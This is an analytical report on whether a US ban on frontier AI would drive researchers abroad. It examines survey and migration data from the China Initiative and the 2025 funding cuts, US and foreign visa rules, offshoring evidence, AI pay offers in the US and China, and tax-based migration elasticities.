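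The 61 percent is probably too high. Chinese-American professional associations forwarded the invitation to their members, and nobody knows how many people saw it. Xie and colleagues warn that scientists affected by the Initiative were more likely to reply, and that respondents knew the survey's purpose. In a University of Michigan survey of Asian and Chinese faculty at five universities, which had a 32 percent response rate, 32 percent of respondents had thought about moving to Asia and 26 percent about moving to Canada, Europe, Australia or New Zealand. In Xie's survey, a little under half had considered each of those destinations.

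To count actual departures, Xie's team searched publication records for scientists with Chinese surnames who published their first paper from a US institution and later replaced their US affiliation with a Chinese one. They found 1,062 such moves in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021, a 40 percent increase.

It is unclear whether the Initiative caused this increase, because the number of moves had already been rising for years. In Xie's figures, it grew by about 11 percent a year from 2014 to 2018 and about 12 percent a year from 2018 to 2021. If the earlier growth rate had continued, there would have been about 1,465 moves in 2021, 25 fewer than the actual number. Extending the earlier rise as a straight line gives about 1,340, or 150 fewer. Pandemic travel restrictions may have hidden a larger effect. Growth did speed up in engineering and computer science, the fields closest to AI, from about 9 to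 15 percent a year, but the difference is a few dozen people.

Journalists usually cite a higher estimate. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain*, a brief on the 2023 journal version of the study, puts the increase in departures after 2018 at 75 percent. This estimate covers moves to every country, which rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Neither version of the study has a comparison group, so the before-and-after comparison counts growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of the Initiative.

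The brief is more useful on where people went. In 2010, 48 percent of the leavers moved to mainland China or Hong Kong, and by 2021 the share was 67 percent. A third still went elsewhere in 2021, even though this group has closer ties to China than any other. China's growing research budgets must explain part of the shift, but a policy that treats people as suspects because of their ties to a rival is also a plausible cause.

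It is impossible to calculate how far the 61 percent overstated departures, because the survey covered mostly tenured and tenure-track faculty, while the departures include people who had just finished a doctorate, and Xie's team doesn't give the total number of people who could have left. The team calls the number of returnees "very small" relative to all Chinese-American scientists and engineers. For comparison, US universities awarded 5,730 science and engineering doctorates to students from China in 2020, nearly four times the number of moves to China in 2021.

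Many more scientists stayed but changed how they worked. In Xie's survey, 45 percent of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them, most often because they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. That study also found that life-science researchers with earlier Chinese collaborations published less after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began its own investigations. A restriction can therefore reduce research at home well before many people emigrate.

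### US scientists since the 2025 funding cuts

The second episode is closer to a very broad funding limit. In early 2025 the Trump administration terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. It also revoked the visas or ended the immigration status of more than 1,400 international students and scholars.

In March 2025 the journal Nature asked readers whether they were considering leaving the United States because of the Trump administration's disruptions to science. Eos, a magazine for earth and space scientists, reported that 75.3 percent of 1,600 respondents were. Nature had recruited them through its website, newsletter and social media. Rascius (2025), in *75% of scientists in US weigh leaving amid Trump 'disruptions to science'*, reports that a Nature editor said they were not a representative sample. Scoles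 (2026), in *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad—and they aren't looking back*, writes that the trend was especially apparent among younger scientists, but by her own figures 78 percent of the postdocs and doctoral students who replied (803 of 1,030) were considering a move, only slightly more than the share of all respondents.

A better survey from the same month gave a much lower figure. *Before the Exodus* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) used a list of 13,240 doctoral students and postdocs from a study of how biomedical laboratories are managed. That study was already under way when the cuts began, so people were not chosen for their grievances. Of the 916 who replied, 72 percent said they were likely or very likely to stay in the United States. The other 28 percent were unsure or expected to leave, compared with Nature's 75 percent. Much of the difference may come from the wording,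 since a person can consider leaving and still expect to stay.

When the same respondents recalled how they had felt six months earlier, 93 percent said they would have been likely to stay. People may remember the past as better than it was. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) notes that about a quarter of the respondents had answered one of the questions before 2025, and that their recollections showed no sign of this bias. But that question was about satisfaction with the PhD, not about staying in the country. Sadun told the Gazette that she knew several scientists who had already relocated, and that people do not always do what they say they will.

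Job applications rose along with intentions to leave, but by less. US scientists sent nearly a third more applications for jobs abroad in the first quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024, according to a Nature analysis cited in Michigan Public's *After Trump's reelection, these U.S. scientists found jobs in the U.K*. Times Higher Education's *UK job applications from US-based staff rise by a quarter* (2026) found a 21 percent increase over the whole year on another academic jobs site. Because one person can send many applications, neither figure shows how many people applied.

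The best record of actual moves comes from physics. Every winter the American Institute of Physics asks the previous academic year's new PhDs where they are living, and asks advisers about those who do not reply. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that 29 percent of non-citizens who graduated in 2024–25 had left the country by the following winter, up from 16 percent in the class before. This was the largest one-year rise in the institute's reliable data. Almost 12 percent of US citizens in the 2024–25 class had also left, up from 9 percent one year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate*) and 5 percent two years earlier.

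Mulvey sets these moves beside the biomedical survey, whose results also differ by citizenship, and concludes that the intentions are consistent with real changes in behavior. The direction is the same, but the sizes are not:

| Group | Fall in the share of biomedical trainees likely to stay | Rise in the share of new physics PhDs living abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens | 31 points | 13 points |
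| US citizens | 16 points | 3 points in one year, 7 in two |

For non-citizens, the change in behavior was about two-fifths as large as the change in stated intentions. For citizens, it was between one-fifth and just over two-fifths as large, depending on the starting year. This is a loose comparison between two fields, and it uses new graduates, the group most able to move. But the physicists had less than a year to leave, while the biomedical trainees gave no date. The institute did not ask why people left, and some non-citizens may have gone because they could not get a visa.

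A survey of about 1,000 NIH-funded researchers gives a less direct measure. Thirteen percent said their laboratories had lost researchers to other countries because of the funding changes (quoted in Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, 2026). This is the share who reported any loss from their laboratories, not the share of researchers who left. The laboratories on Azoulay's list had between five and six trainees each. If every affected laboratory had been that size and had lost one trainee, the loss would have been 2 or 3 percent of trainees. Some laboratories surely lost more than one, but the result would still be well below the 28 percent who no longer thought they were likely to stay.

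There is no national total of researchers who have left. The Associated Press's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) concluded in October that there was no way to quantify the overall change, though universities could readily name top faculty they had lost. Scoles reports that more than 10,000 people with science and engineering doctorates had left or lost federal jobs by early 2026, but most of them may well have stayed in the country.

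Reporters have kept lists of scientists who move to China. McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong of CNN found at least 85 who had left the United States for full-time posts at Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025. The list includes over half a dozen AI experts. Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025) cites a count of about 850 departures since 2011. Xie's publication records contain more moves than that in 2018 alone. Reporters notice the scientists whom universities announce in press releases, so their lists are good evidence that eminent people are leaving, but not of how many.

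### Why more people consider leaving than leave

The surveys above were answered mostly by people who cared enough to respond, and in several, respondents were asked only whether they had thought about leaving. Better sampling and wording would remove part of the gap between how many researchers consider leaving and how many leave, but the rest comes from the difficulty of moving.

Scientists need jobs to go to, and foreign governments have created few compared with the number of people who say they are interested. Canada is spending more than $1 billion to attract researchers, including Canadians abroad, and the European Union has committed hundreds of millions. Yet according to a February 2026 Nature headline listed by the Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026), only "dozens" of researchers are moving from the United States to France. These schemes are also slow. Kenneth Long,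 an American particle physicist, moved to France in February 2026 through a program the French national research center had launched ten months earlier. Some people who considered leaving in March 2025 may therefore still go.

Family circumstances also affect who leaves. Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist with tenure at the University of California, Irvine, accepted a post at University College London despite a pay cut. Her partner, an aerospace engineer, could also find work in London. Otherwise, Peters might have remained in the majority who thought about leaving but stayed. Halley Froehlich, a marine scientist, moved from California to Finland with her husband and daughter after delays to federal grants added to worries about school safety and gun violence. Few people emigrate for one reason, so it is hard to say how many departures a policy caused, even when those who leave explain why.

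Pay deters AI researchers from leaving more than it deters most other researchers. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a New York policy institute, said that American technology firms still pay better, and the article reports that Silicon Valley pay packages are often double or triple those in China. A ban on frontier AI would weaken this deterrent, because American companies could no longer pay anyone to do the banned work. The ratio of moves to intentions in physics could then underestimate how many AI researchers would leave. It could also overestimate the number, because frontier researchers need chips that few foreign employers have.

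Scientists who expect a policy to be reversed have a further reason to wait. Courts and Congress blocked or undid some of the 2025 cuts. Even some scientists who leave keep open the option of returning. Ron Mangun and Tamara Swaab, neuroscientists who are moving from the University of California, Davis, to Birmingham in England, will keep emeritus positions at Davis. Mangun expects American voters to restore research funding eventually.

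## US visa limits and where the work goes

A scientist who wants to wait out a bad policy needs permission to stay in the country. US citizens and permanent residents ("green card" holders) have it, but researchers on temporary work visas can generally stay only while they keep the job their visa is tied to. A ban on frontier AI would end many such jobs at once, and some of the people who held them would have to leave even if they wanted to stay.

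### The visas that AI researchers hold

The most widely used work visa for skilled foreigners is the H-1B, for jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree. The employer applies for it, and it lasts three years, renewable once. Companies typically use it to hire foreign students from American universities, according to interviews that Glennon (2019) conducted for *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*

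The H-1B program offers 65,000 visas a year and another 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, as Raymond (2026) explains in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Demand is much higher, so the government holds a lottery. For the 2026 fiscal year it selected about 120,000 of some 344,000 eligible entries, more than the number of visas because some employers would not follow through. In December 2025 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule that weights the lottery by pay, from one entry for a job at the lowest of four wage levels to four entries at the highest, which favors frontier laboratories.

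The annual H-1B limit does not apply to universities and nonprofit research institutes, or to people who change jobs after being counted under it. A researcher who won the lottery through an AI company could therefore move to a drug company or a university without entering the lottery again. Someone who came in through a university's exemption usually has to enter the lottery before joining a company.

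The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no annual limit and no lottery. A scientist qualifies with a major international prize or by meeting at least three of eight criteria, which include important original work, scholarly articles, judging the work of others and high pay. Many senior people at frontier laboratories could probably qualify. A junior engineer whose best work is a company secret may find it harder. An O-1 holder also needs a sponsor in the United States.

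Researchers with a green card no longer depend on a sponsor, but the wait for one varies with the applicant's country of birth. Congress makes about 140,000 employment-based green cards available each year, including those for spouses and children, and people born in any one country can normally receive no more than 7 percent of them. Indians with advanced degrees often wait more than a decade, and people born in China wait several years. Five years after a German and an Indian join the same laboratory, the German may therefore be a permanent resident while the Indian still depends on an employer.

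### Sixty days to find another job

Since January 2017, most skilled workers on US visas who lose a job have had a grace period of up to 60 days to find another, or until their visa expires if that is sooner. Shen (2026), in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, adds that workers can use the grace period only once in each authorized period of stay, that it does not give them permission to work, and that the government can shorten it in individual cases.

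The National Law Review, a legal news site, lists four filings that let a worker stay beyond the 60 days while awaiting a decision: a new employer's petition, an application for another temporary status, a green-card application, and a request for a work permit on the ground of "compelling circumstances". Most people still in the green-card queue cannot use the third option, because they cannot file that application until their turn is near.

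The Trump administration proposed a rule on September 11, 2026 that would abolish the 60-day grace period for H-1B visa holders who lose their jobs. They would have to leave as soon as their employment ended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration proposes axing grace period for H-1B visa holders after job loss* (2026). The official abstract, reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026), says the change would restore a direct link between a foreigner's status and the job that justified it. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Shen asked the department to withdraw the plan and warned that it would push talent out of the American labor market. The public had posted 31,383 comments by the closing date, according to IANS's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026). The rule had not taken effect at that point.

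If a ban on frontier AI led a laboratory to dismiss everyone who worked on its large training runs, the visa holders among them would have 60 days to persuade another employer to file a petition. Their former colleagues and the staff of every other frontier laboratory would be looking for work at the same time. Many visa holders would still succeed, because people who can train large models can do plenty of work that would remain legal. Those who did not would have to leave the country, even if they supported the ban.

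The laboratory could also keep its staff and give them permitted work. If their duties changed substantially, it might have to file amended petitions. It could not put H-1B workers on unpaid leave during a pause, because employers must pay them even when they have no work. Keeping them could also cause political trouble. The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) describes a September 2026 order that calls for closer scrutiny of companies accused of laying off Americans while using the H-1B program. A laboratory that shrank after a ban would risk that accusation if it dismissed Americans and kept H-1B workers.

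If 35 percent of the 2,000 restricted people in the earlier invented example were of Chinese origin, as at American institutions in the 2025 conference data, there would be 700 of them. If half of those were on temporary visas and a tenth of the visa holders failed to find a sponsor in time, 35 people would have to leave. Both of these last two shares are guesses. If the 700 moved to China at the same rate as the 2019 cohort, only about 13 would go there in an ordinary year. Some of the 35 would go to other countries, but visa rules alone could plausibly cause more departures to China than happen in a normal year, without anyone having decided that they would rather work there.

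Immigration trouble ranked low among researchers' reasons for moving in the 2019 survey. But those researchers could choose whether to move, so the ranking would be a poor guide to what happens when a visa runs out.

### Glennon's study of offshoring

A company that cannot keep a researcher in the United States can still have the work done abroad. Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied what American multinationals did when they could not get the H-1B visas they wanted.

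Employers apply for these visas in two stages. They first file a form with the Labor Department for each job they might fill, and there is no limit on these forms. They then petition the immigration service, where the annual limit applies. The gap between the two numbers shows how many foreign workers each company wanted and did not get. Glennon matched these records with confidential government surveys of the same companies' foreign affiliates, including how many people they employed in each country.

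Companies that want many visas may also have other reasons to hire abroad. A fast-growing software company would request more visas and hire more people in Bangalore, even if every request succeeded. Glennon dealt with this problem in two ways. The first was to compare companies that relied heavily on the H-1B with companies that did not, using the 2004 cut in the visa limit from 195,000 to 65,000. The second was to use the lotteries held in years of high demand. Two companies can enter the same number of applicants and win different numbers of visas by luck, so a difference in their later hiring abroad is unlikely to come from a difference in their plans.

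Both methods showed that visa limits increased employment abroad. After the 2004 cut, companies that depended on skilled foreigners increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27 percent more than other companies did, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020). Some expanded existing affiliates, and some opened affiliates in new countries. Glennon (2020) put the average at 0.4 hires abroad for each visa refused, and at 0.9 for the most globalized companies, which already had offices in many countries. Research-intensive jobs were the most affected.

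The lottery result is the more convincing of the two, because the years after 2004 were also a boom for Indian software services, and the companies that used the most H-1B visas may have been the best placed to profit from it. Glennon acknowledged at the outset that visa limits could also reduce offshoring. Immigrants help their employers set up offices in their home countries, so a company with fewer Indian engineers in Seattle might find it harder to expand in Hyderabad. Any such effect was evidently smaller than the opposite effect.

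The new jobs were concentrated in China, India and Canada. Of these, only China is an obvious rival of the United States in AI, and American companies have since become more wary of placing AI work there. In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had asked several hundred of its cloud and AI staff in China to consider transferring to countries such as the United States, Ireland and Australia. A company moving frontier research abroad today would be more likely to choose London, Toronto or Bangalore than Beijing.

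Glennon's data show how many people an affiliate employs, but not who they are. If a company could not get a visa for an engineer from Shanghai and its Vancouver office grew by one, the new employee could have been that engineer or a Canadian hired locally. If a company rebuilt a frontier AI project abroad with mostly local staff, some of the tacit knowledge would stay with its American researchers, though a few transferred employees might be enough to pass on the most important part.

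The figures of 0.4 and 0.9 do not carry over directly to a ban. The visa limit made some workers harder to hire but left the work legal in the United States, so companies could respond by hiring Americans. A ban on the work would remove that option and give companies a stronger reason to go abroad. But it could also penalize companies for relocating, as the Sanders-Casar plan might, whereas the H-1B rules did not forbid companies to hire in Vancouver. The people in Glennon's data mostly needed an office and a computer, while a frontier training run needs a very large data center, which is harder to open than a branch office.

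### Canada's permit for H-1B holders

Canada has long benefited from American visa limits. Microsoft opened a development center in Vancouver in 2007, partly to employ people it could not bring to the United States. In 2023 the Canadian government recruited H-1B holders directly. It offered them open work permits of up to three years, valid with almost any employer in Canada, and let their families come too.

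Applications opened on July 16, 2023, with a limit of 10,000, not counting family members. They closed the next day because the limit had been reached. The government had expected to keep the offer open for up to a year.

The 10,000 places filled quickly, which shows that many H-1B holders wanted an alternative, but not that 10,000 of them wanted to leave. Applicants did not have to resign from their American jobs, and those who feared a layoff could keep the Canadian permit in reserve. Applying required money and paperwork, so it was a slightly stronger sign of intent than telling a survey that one might move, but a much weaker one than moving. The number of places was also small compared with the H-1B population, which the US government estimated at about 580,000 in 2019. Canada set the limit, so demand might have been several times higher.

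The Canadian permit did not require a job offer, which is the feature that would matter most under a ban. A researcher who had just lost a frontier job could have moved to Toronto and then looked for work. Canada could reopen such a program within weeks of an American ban, and its federal budget of November 2025 promised a faster route for H-1B holders. That would give researchers an alternative to going home. They could continue the banned work in Canada only if Canada had not joined the ban and someone there had the necessary chips.

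### Two US orders that limit arrivals

Two presidential orders have limited who can come to the United States. Both are relevant to a ban because a researcher who leaves may later want to return.

President Trump issued Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. It does not cover undergraduates, permanent residents or people on H-1B visas. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the order by September 2020. President Biden kept it, and consulates refused nearly 2,000 visas because of it in the 2021 fiscal year.

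The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated in 2021 that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. Counting visa refusals is not enough to check this estimate, because students who expect to be refused may not apply. The order may have kept some military research out of American laboratories, but it also left some able students to take their doctorates in China.

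The later order concerns money. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, for which employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000. It did not apply to renewals or to foreigners already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs. The courts have disagreed about it:

- In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld the fee, ruling that the president's power to restrict the entry of foreigners covered it. The Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities appealed within a week, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen.
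- On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by 20 states, as CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. Sorokin held that it was a tax that Congress had never authorized.
- On July 24 an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend Sorokin's ruling while it considered the government's appeal. A further challenge was pending in California, according to the National Law Review.

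Trump nevertheless extended the order for another year in September 2026. The government still could not collect the fee, and both appeals were undecided, according to Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

The main measured effect of the fee is that few employers paid it, as Raymond reports. Employers may have hired foreign graduates already in the United States, to whom the fee did not apply, waited for the courts, given up, or hired abroad. Geo News reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is among the large H-1B users that have moved to expand in India, but links this to general changes in how the government screens and processes visa applicants. Alphabet's expansion would be consistent with Glennon's findings, but one company expanding in a country where it was already growing is not much evidence.

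If a higher court revived the fee, departures would be harder to reverse. A researcher who lost a frontier job and left the country would probably need a new petition from abroad if an American employer wanted them back two years later, and the employer would then owe the fee. A frontier laboratory could afford it for a senior scientist, but a university or a young company often could not. A government that planned to lift its ban eventually would have reason to exempt returning researchers from the fee.

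### China's visa for scientists

While the US limits visas, China has been trying to attract foreign scientists. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young foreigners with degrees or research experience in science and technology, who can apply without an invitation from a Chinese employer. It has also offered foreign scientists lucrative grants. However, The Straits Times reports that China still struggles to recruit them.

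The 2025 conference data include very few foreigners working in China, but researchers submitted those papers months before the K visa existed, so the data cannot measure its effect. Later editions of the count will be a better test. Language, distance from family and doubts about political freedom would deter many foreigners whatever the visa rules, and a ban in the United States would not change any of these.

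Chinese citizens need no visa to return to China, so the country's poor record with foreigners is weak evidence of whether Chinese citizens would go. People born in China who have become Americans are an intermediate case. They lost their Chinese citizenship when they naturalized because China does not recognize dual nationality. They would have to apply as foreigners, though they know the language and often have family there. Anyone who returned might find it difficult to leave, since China has begun to limit foreign travel by some AI staff.

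### Talent visas in Britain and other countries

Britain's Global Talent visa is among the best suited to a researcher who has suddenly lost a job. It requires no job offer, has no annual limit, and lets the holder change employers freely. Scientists can usually settle permanently after three years. Most applicants first need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society, which judges whether they are leaders or potential leaders in their field.

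The standard wait for a British visa has been up to about 11 weeks, including up to eight for the endorsement and about three for the visa itself, while the American grace period is less than nine weeks. Some academics qualify for a faster decision, and anyone could apply early if Congress announced a ban well before it took effect. But a Chinese engineer who applied on the day of the layoff might have to wait for the visa in China, where local employers would have several weeks to make an offer.

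Outside the United States, the European Union's Blue Card generally requires a job offer at a minimum salary. Singapore offers a five-year pass, not tied to one employer, to people who earn at least 30,000 Singapore dollars a month, and many frontier researchers earn more than that. The United Arab Emirates offers ten-year residence to selected scientists and engineers. Neither Singapore nor the Emirates is plainly a rival or an ally of the United States in AI. The Emirates is also building very large data centers, so a researcher who wanted to continue frontier work might find it more useful than most of Europe.

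US allies may also refuse some of the researchers the United States would most like them to take. Britain requires Chinese citizens, but not Americans or EU citizens, to get security clearance for many research posts and postgraduate courses in sensitive technologies. If allied governments grew more suspicious after an American ban, Chinese researchers would have fewer alternatives to China.

### Who could go where

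Citizenship would therefore affect both who had to leave and where they could go at short notice:

| Researcher | If a ban ends the job | Where they can work without a new visa or permit |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Can stay | Only the United States, unless they hold a second citizenship |
| Green-card holder | Can stay, but may lose the card after a long absence | The United States and their own country |
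| Chinese citizen on an H-1B or O-1 | Must find a sponsor or another status, or leave | China |
| Indian citizen on an H-1B or O-1 | The same | India |
| EU citizen on an H-1B or O-1 | The same | Any of the 27 EU countries |

US citizens could stay indefinitely and would need a foreign government's permission to work anywhere else. Chinese citizens on temporary visas could stay only for a limited time, and the only country guaranteed to admit them would be China, which the ban's drafters most want to keep behind. For them, the third of the claim's four links, that the rival admits them, holds automatically.

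Seniority also affects who can move. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, who expects that elite researchers and founders may still have the money and contacts to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. Under a ban, a famous scientist could probably choose between an O-1 job on permitted research, a British visa and an offer from Abu Dhabi. A 27-year-old engineer from Wuhan, two years out of a doctorate and with no published work since, might have no option but to fly home within the 60 days.

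Congress could change this at little cost by writing into a ban a longer grace period, say two years, for the people it put out of work, or by giving them an open work permit like Canada's. Researchers who wanted to stay could then change topic without having to find a sponsor in a crowded market. This wouldn't keep researchers who wanted to continue frontier work abroad, but it would stop the government from sending home people who wanted to stay. The proposal to end the grace period altogether would make forced departures more common.

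## Pay offers to AI researchers and the effect of money on migration

Researchers who can choose where to live will also compare what they would earn in each place. In 2025 American companies made some of the largest pay offers ever made to scientists, but they were mostly competing for people who already lived in the United States. Older studies of taxes give better evidence of how money affects the choice of country, because a tax change alters how much of their pay people keep in one place but leaves the job much the same.

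### Meta's recruitment in 2025

In June 2025 Meta created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The company had spent heavily on its Llama models without catching up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, met potential recruits at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

The best-known figure came from Sam Altman, the head of Meta's competitor OpenAI, who said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering many of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Quartz's *Sam Altman says Meta is dangling $100 million signing bonuses* quotes him as saying that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Altman may have had a reason to choose a high number, since a real offer of $10 million looks disappointing to someone who has heard about $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees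 that Altman was "being dishonest", as Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*. Lucas Beyer, who had just left OpenAI for Meta, called the signing bonus "fake news".

According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, Bosworth told staff that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation, and that the highest pay went to a small number of leadership roles. *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, from OODA Loop, summarises a WIRED report based on unnamed sources. WIRED put the top packages at $300 million over four years and reported that Meta had made at least ten very high offers to OpenAI staff, and that one senior researcher had turned down the post of chief scientist. A Meta spokesman called such statements false. None of these contracts is public,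 so the figures are all either leaks or claims by someone with an interest in them. Bloomberg did name a recipient who took the job, reporting that Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's work on foundation models, would receive $200 million over several years.

Meta hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from other AI companies that summer, ten of them from OpenAI. They included Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, and Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's perception team, as Fortune (2025) reported.

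Two of the researchers known for refusing offers from Meta later joined it. Matt Deitke, then 24, turned down $125 million and accepted a revised offer of up to $250 million over four years, according to a New York Times report cited in IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, refused a package that the Wall Street Journal valued at up to $1.5 billion. Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?* presented his refusal as a sign that top researchers preferred independence to money, and quoted Meta calling the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch joined Meta within months, for what his startup described as personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. A refusal may therefore be part of a negotiation, and it does not reliably predict whether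 a researcher will join later.

Some recruits did not stay. Ethan Knight, who had come from Elon Musk's xAI, left the core research group within weeks and returned to OpenAI. The Decoder (2025) at first reported that Avi Verma had also left after less than a month. BrainAI Pro's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025) says that Verma and another recruit, Rishabh Agarwal, reportedly never started there. If so, the core group lost one person in its first two months, fewer than some headlines suggested.

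None of these moves clearly crossed a border. Deitke relocated from Seattle, according to Benzinga, and Pang went from one Californian company to another. The most likely exceptions are Beyer and the colleagues who joined with him, since they had worked in OpenAI's Zurich office (All Global News' *Meta AI Researcher Salaries*), but they could have changed employer without leaving Switzerland. Many of the recruits had emigrated earlier, as students, before they were offered millions. The contest shows that money can move senior researchers between companies a few miles apart, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the same sums would move them to London or Beijing.

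### Pay in the United States and China by late 2026

Competitors responded by raising pay. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees that the company was "recalibrating" compensation. It had already awarded $4.4 billion in stock in one year, more than its revenue. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Google and Meta were giving researchers large stock packages they could turn into cash within months. Several people had just left Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI, and a former OpenAI researcher told the magazine that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise".

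Pay in China has also risen quickly. The most detailed account is a report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which 华尔街见闻 republished as *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. It draws on recruiters and employees and divides the market into tiers. The dollar figures below use an exchange rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

| Group | Yearly package in yuan | In US dollars | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
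| The very top | Over 100 million | Over $14 million | A few in each company's model team |
| Well-known senior researchers | Over 10 million | Over $1.4 million | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| Best new graduates | 5 million or more | $700,000 or more | Dozens at each company |
| Ordinary researchers | 2 to 3 million | $280,000 to $420,000 | The largest group |

A year earlier, an ordinary researcher would have accepted about one million yuan. The top figure is uncertain, and ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts packages for elite specialists at up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million). Even 100 million yuan a year is less than a fifth of the yearly average of WIRED's $300 million over four years. Much of the pay is in shares or options. One doctoral candidate who joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on 6 million yuan told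 36Kr that the package included company options and bonuses as well as cash.

Observers disagree about how these packages compare with American ones. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Damien Ma of Carnegie China called pay at China's leading AI companies "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's, whereas Times Higher Education reported that American packages are often two or three times as large. Both could be right if they refer to different tiers. Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China's Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom* adds to the confusion by describing several million yuan, which is several hundred thousand US dollars, as "millions of US dollars".

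These reports give no separate pay scale for people returning from abroad, so the tiers are the best available guide to what a returnee could earn. Someone who had conducted large training runs at an American laboratory would probably enter near the top. A recruiter told 36Kr that only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. The computing for one full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million, so a researcher who knows which approaches fail can save more than a year's pay by preventing one mistake. 36Kr's interviewees call this knowledge the "recipe". In 2024, ByteDance paid an eight-figure yuan salary to hire Zhou Chang, who had led multimodal pretraining at Alibaba, and the report credits him with a rapid improvement in ByteDance's video models.

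Researchers can pass on technical methods without moving permanently. According to 36Kr, some candidates describe their current team's methods in job interviews, and interviews have become the most common way for technical details to leak. A researcher who flew to Beijing for interviews and then returned to California could pass on valuable details without being counted as an emigrant.

As in the United States, most recorded moves are domestic. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed model team in a year, about 30 of them for Tencent. Chinese companies also use shares to keep their engineers. *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares to keep their engineers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chip designer Cambricon has granted shares to 85 percent of its workforce.

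### How economists measure the response to money

A *migration elasticity* is the percentage change in the number of people living in a place when the income they keep there changes by one percent. Suppose 1,000 foreign engineers live in a country and keep half of what they earn after tax. The government then cuts taxes so that they keep 55 percent, which raises their after-tax income by 10 percent. If the number of foreign engineers rises by 5 percent in response, to 1,050, the elasticity is 0.5.

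*Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) is the main international study. It uses patents to follow inventors in eight rich countries between 1977 and 2000, and focuses on "superstars", the top 1 percent by citations to their patents. Superstars' patents had received about 1,000 citations on average, compared with 11 for the median inventor. Only 4.6 percent of superstars changed country at least once during the period, compared with 0.7 percent of inventors outside the top 5 percent.

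A country that cuts its top tax rate may also be attracting inventors for other reasons, such as a boom in its technology industry. To separate these effects, Akcigit and colleagues compared superstars with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year. A boom should attract both groups, but a cut in the top rate mainly benefits the superstars, who are more likely to earn enough to pay that rate.

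The elasticity was about 0.03 for superstars in their home country and about 1 for foreign superstars. By the study's estimate, cutting the top tax rate from 60 to 50 percent in an average country would keep 1 percent more of the domestic superstars and bring in 26 percent more foreign ones. For the United States, the elasticities were 0.003 and 0.97.

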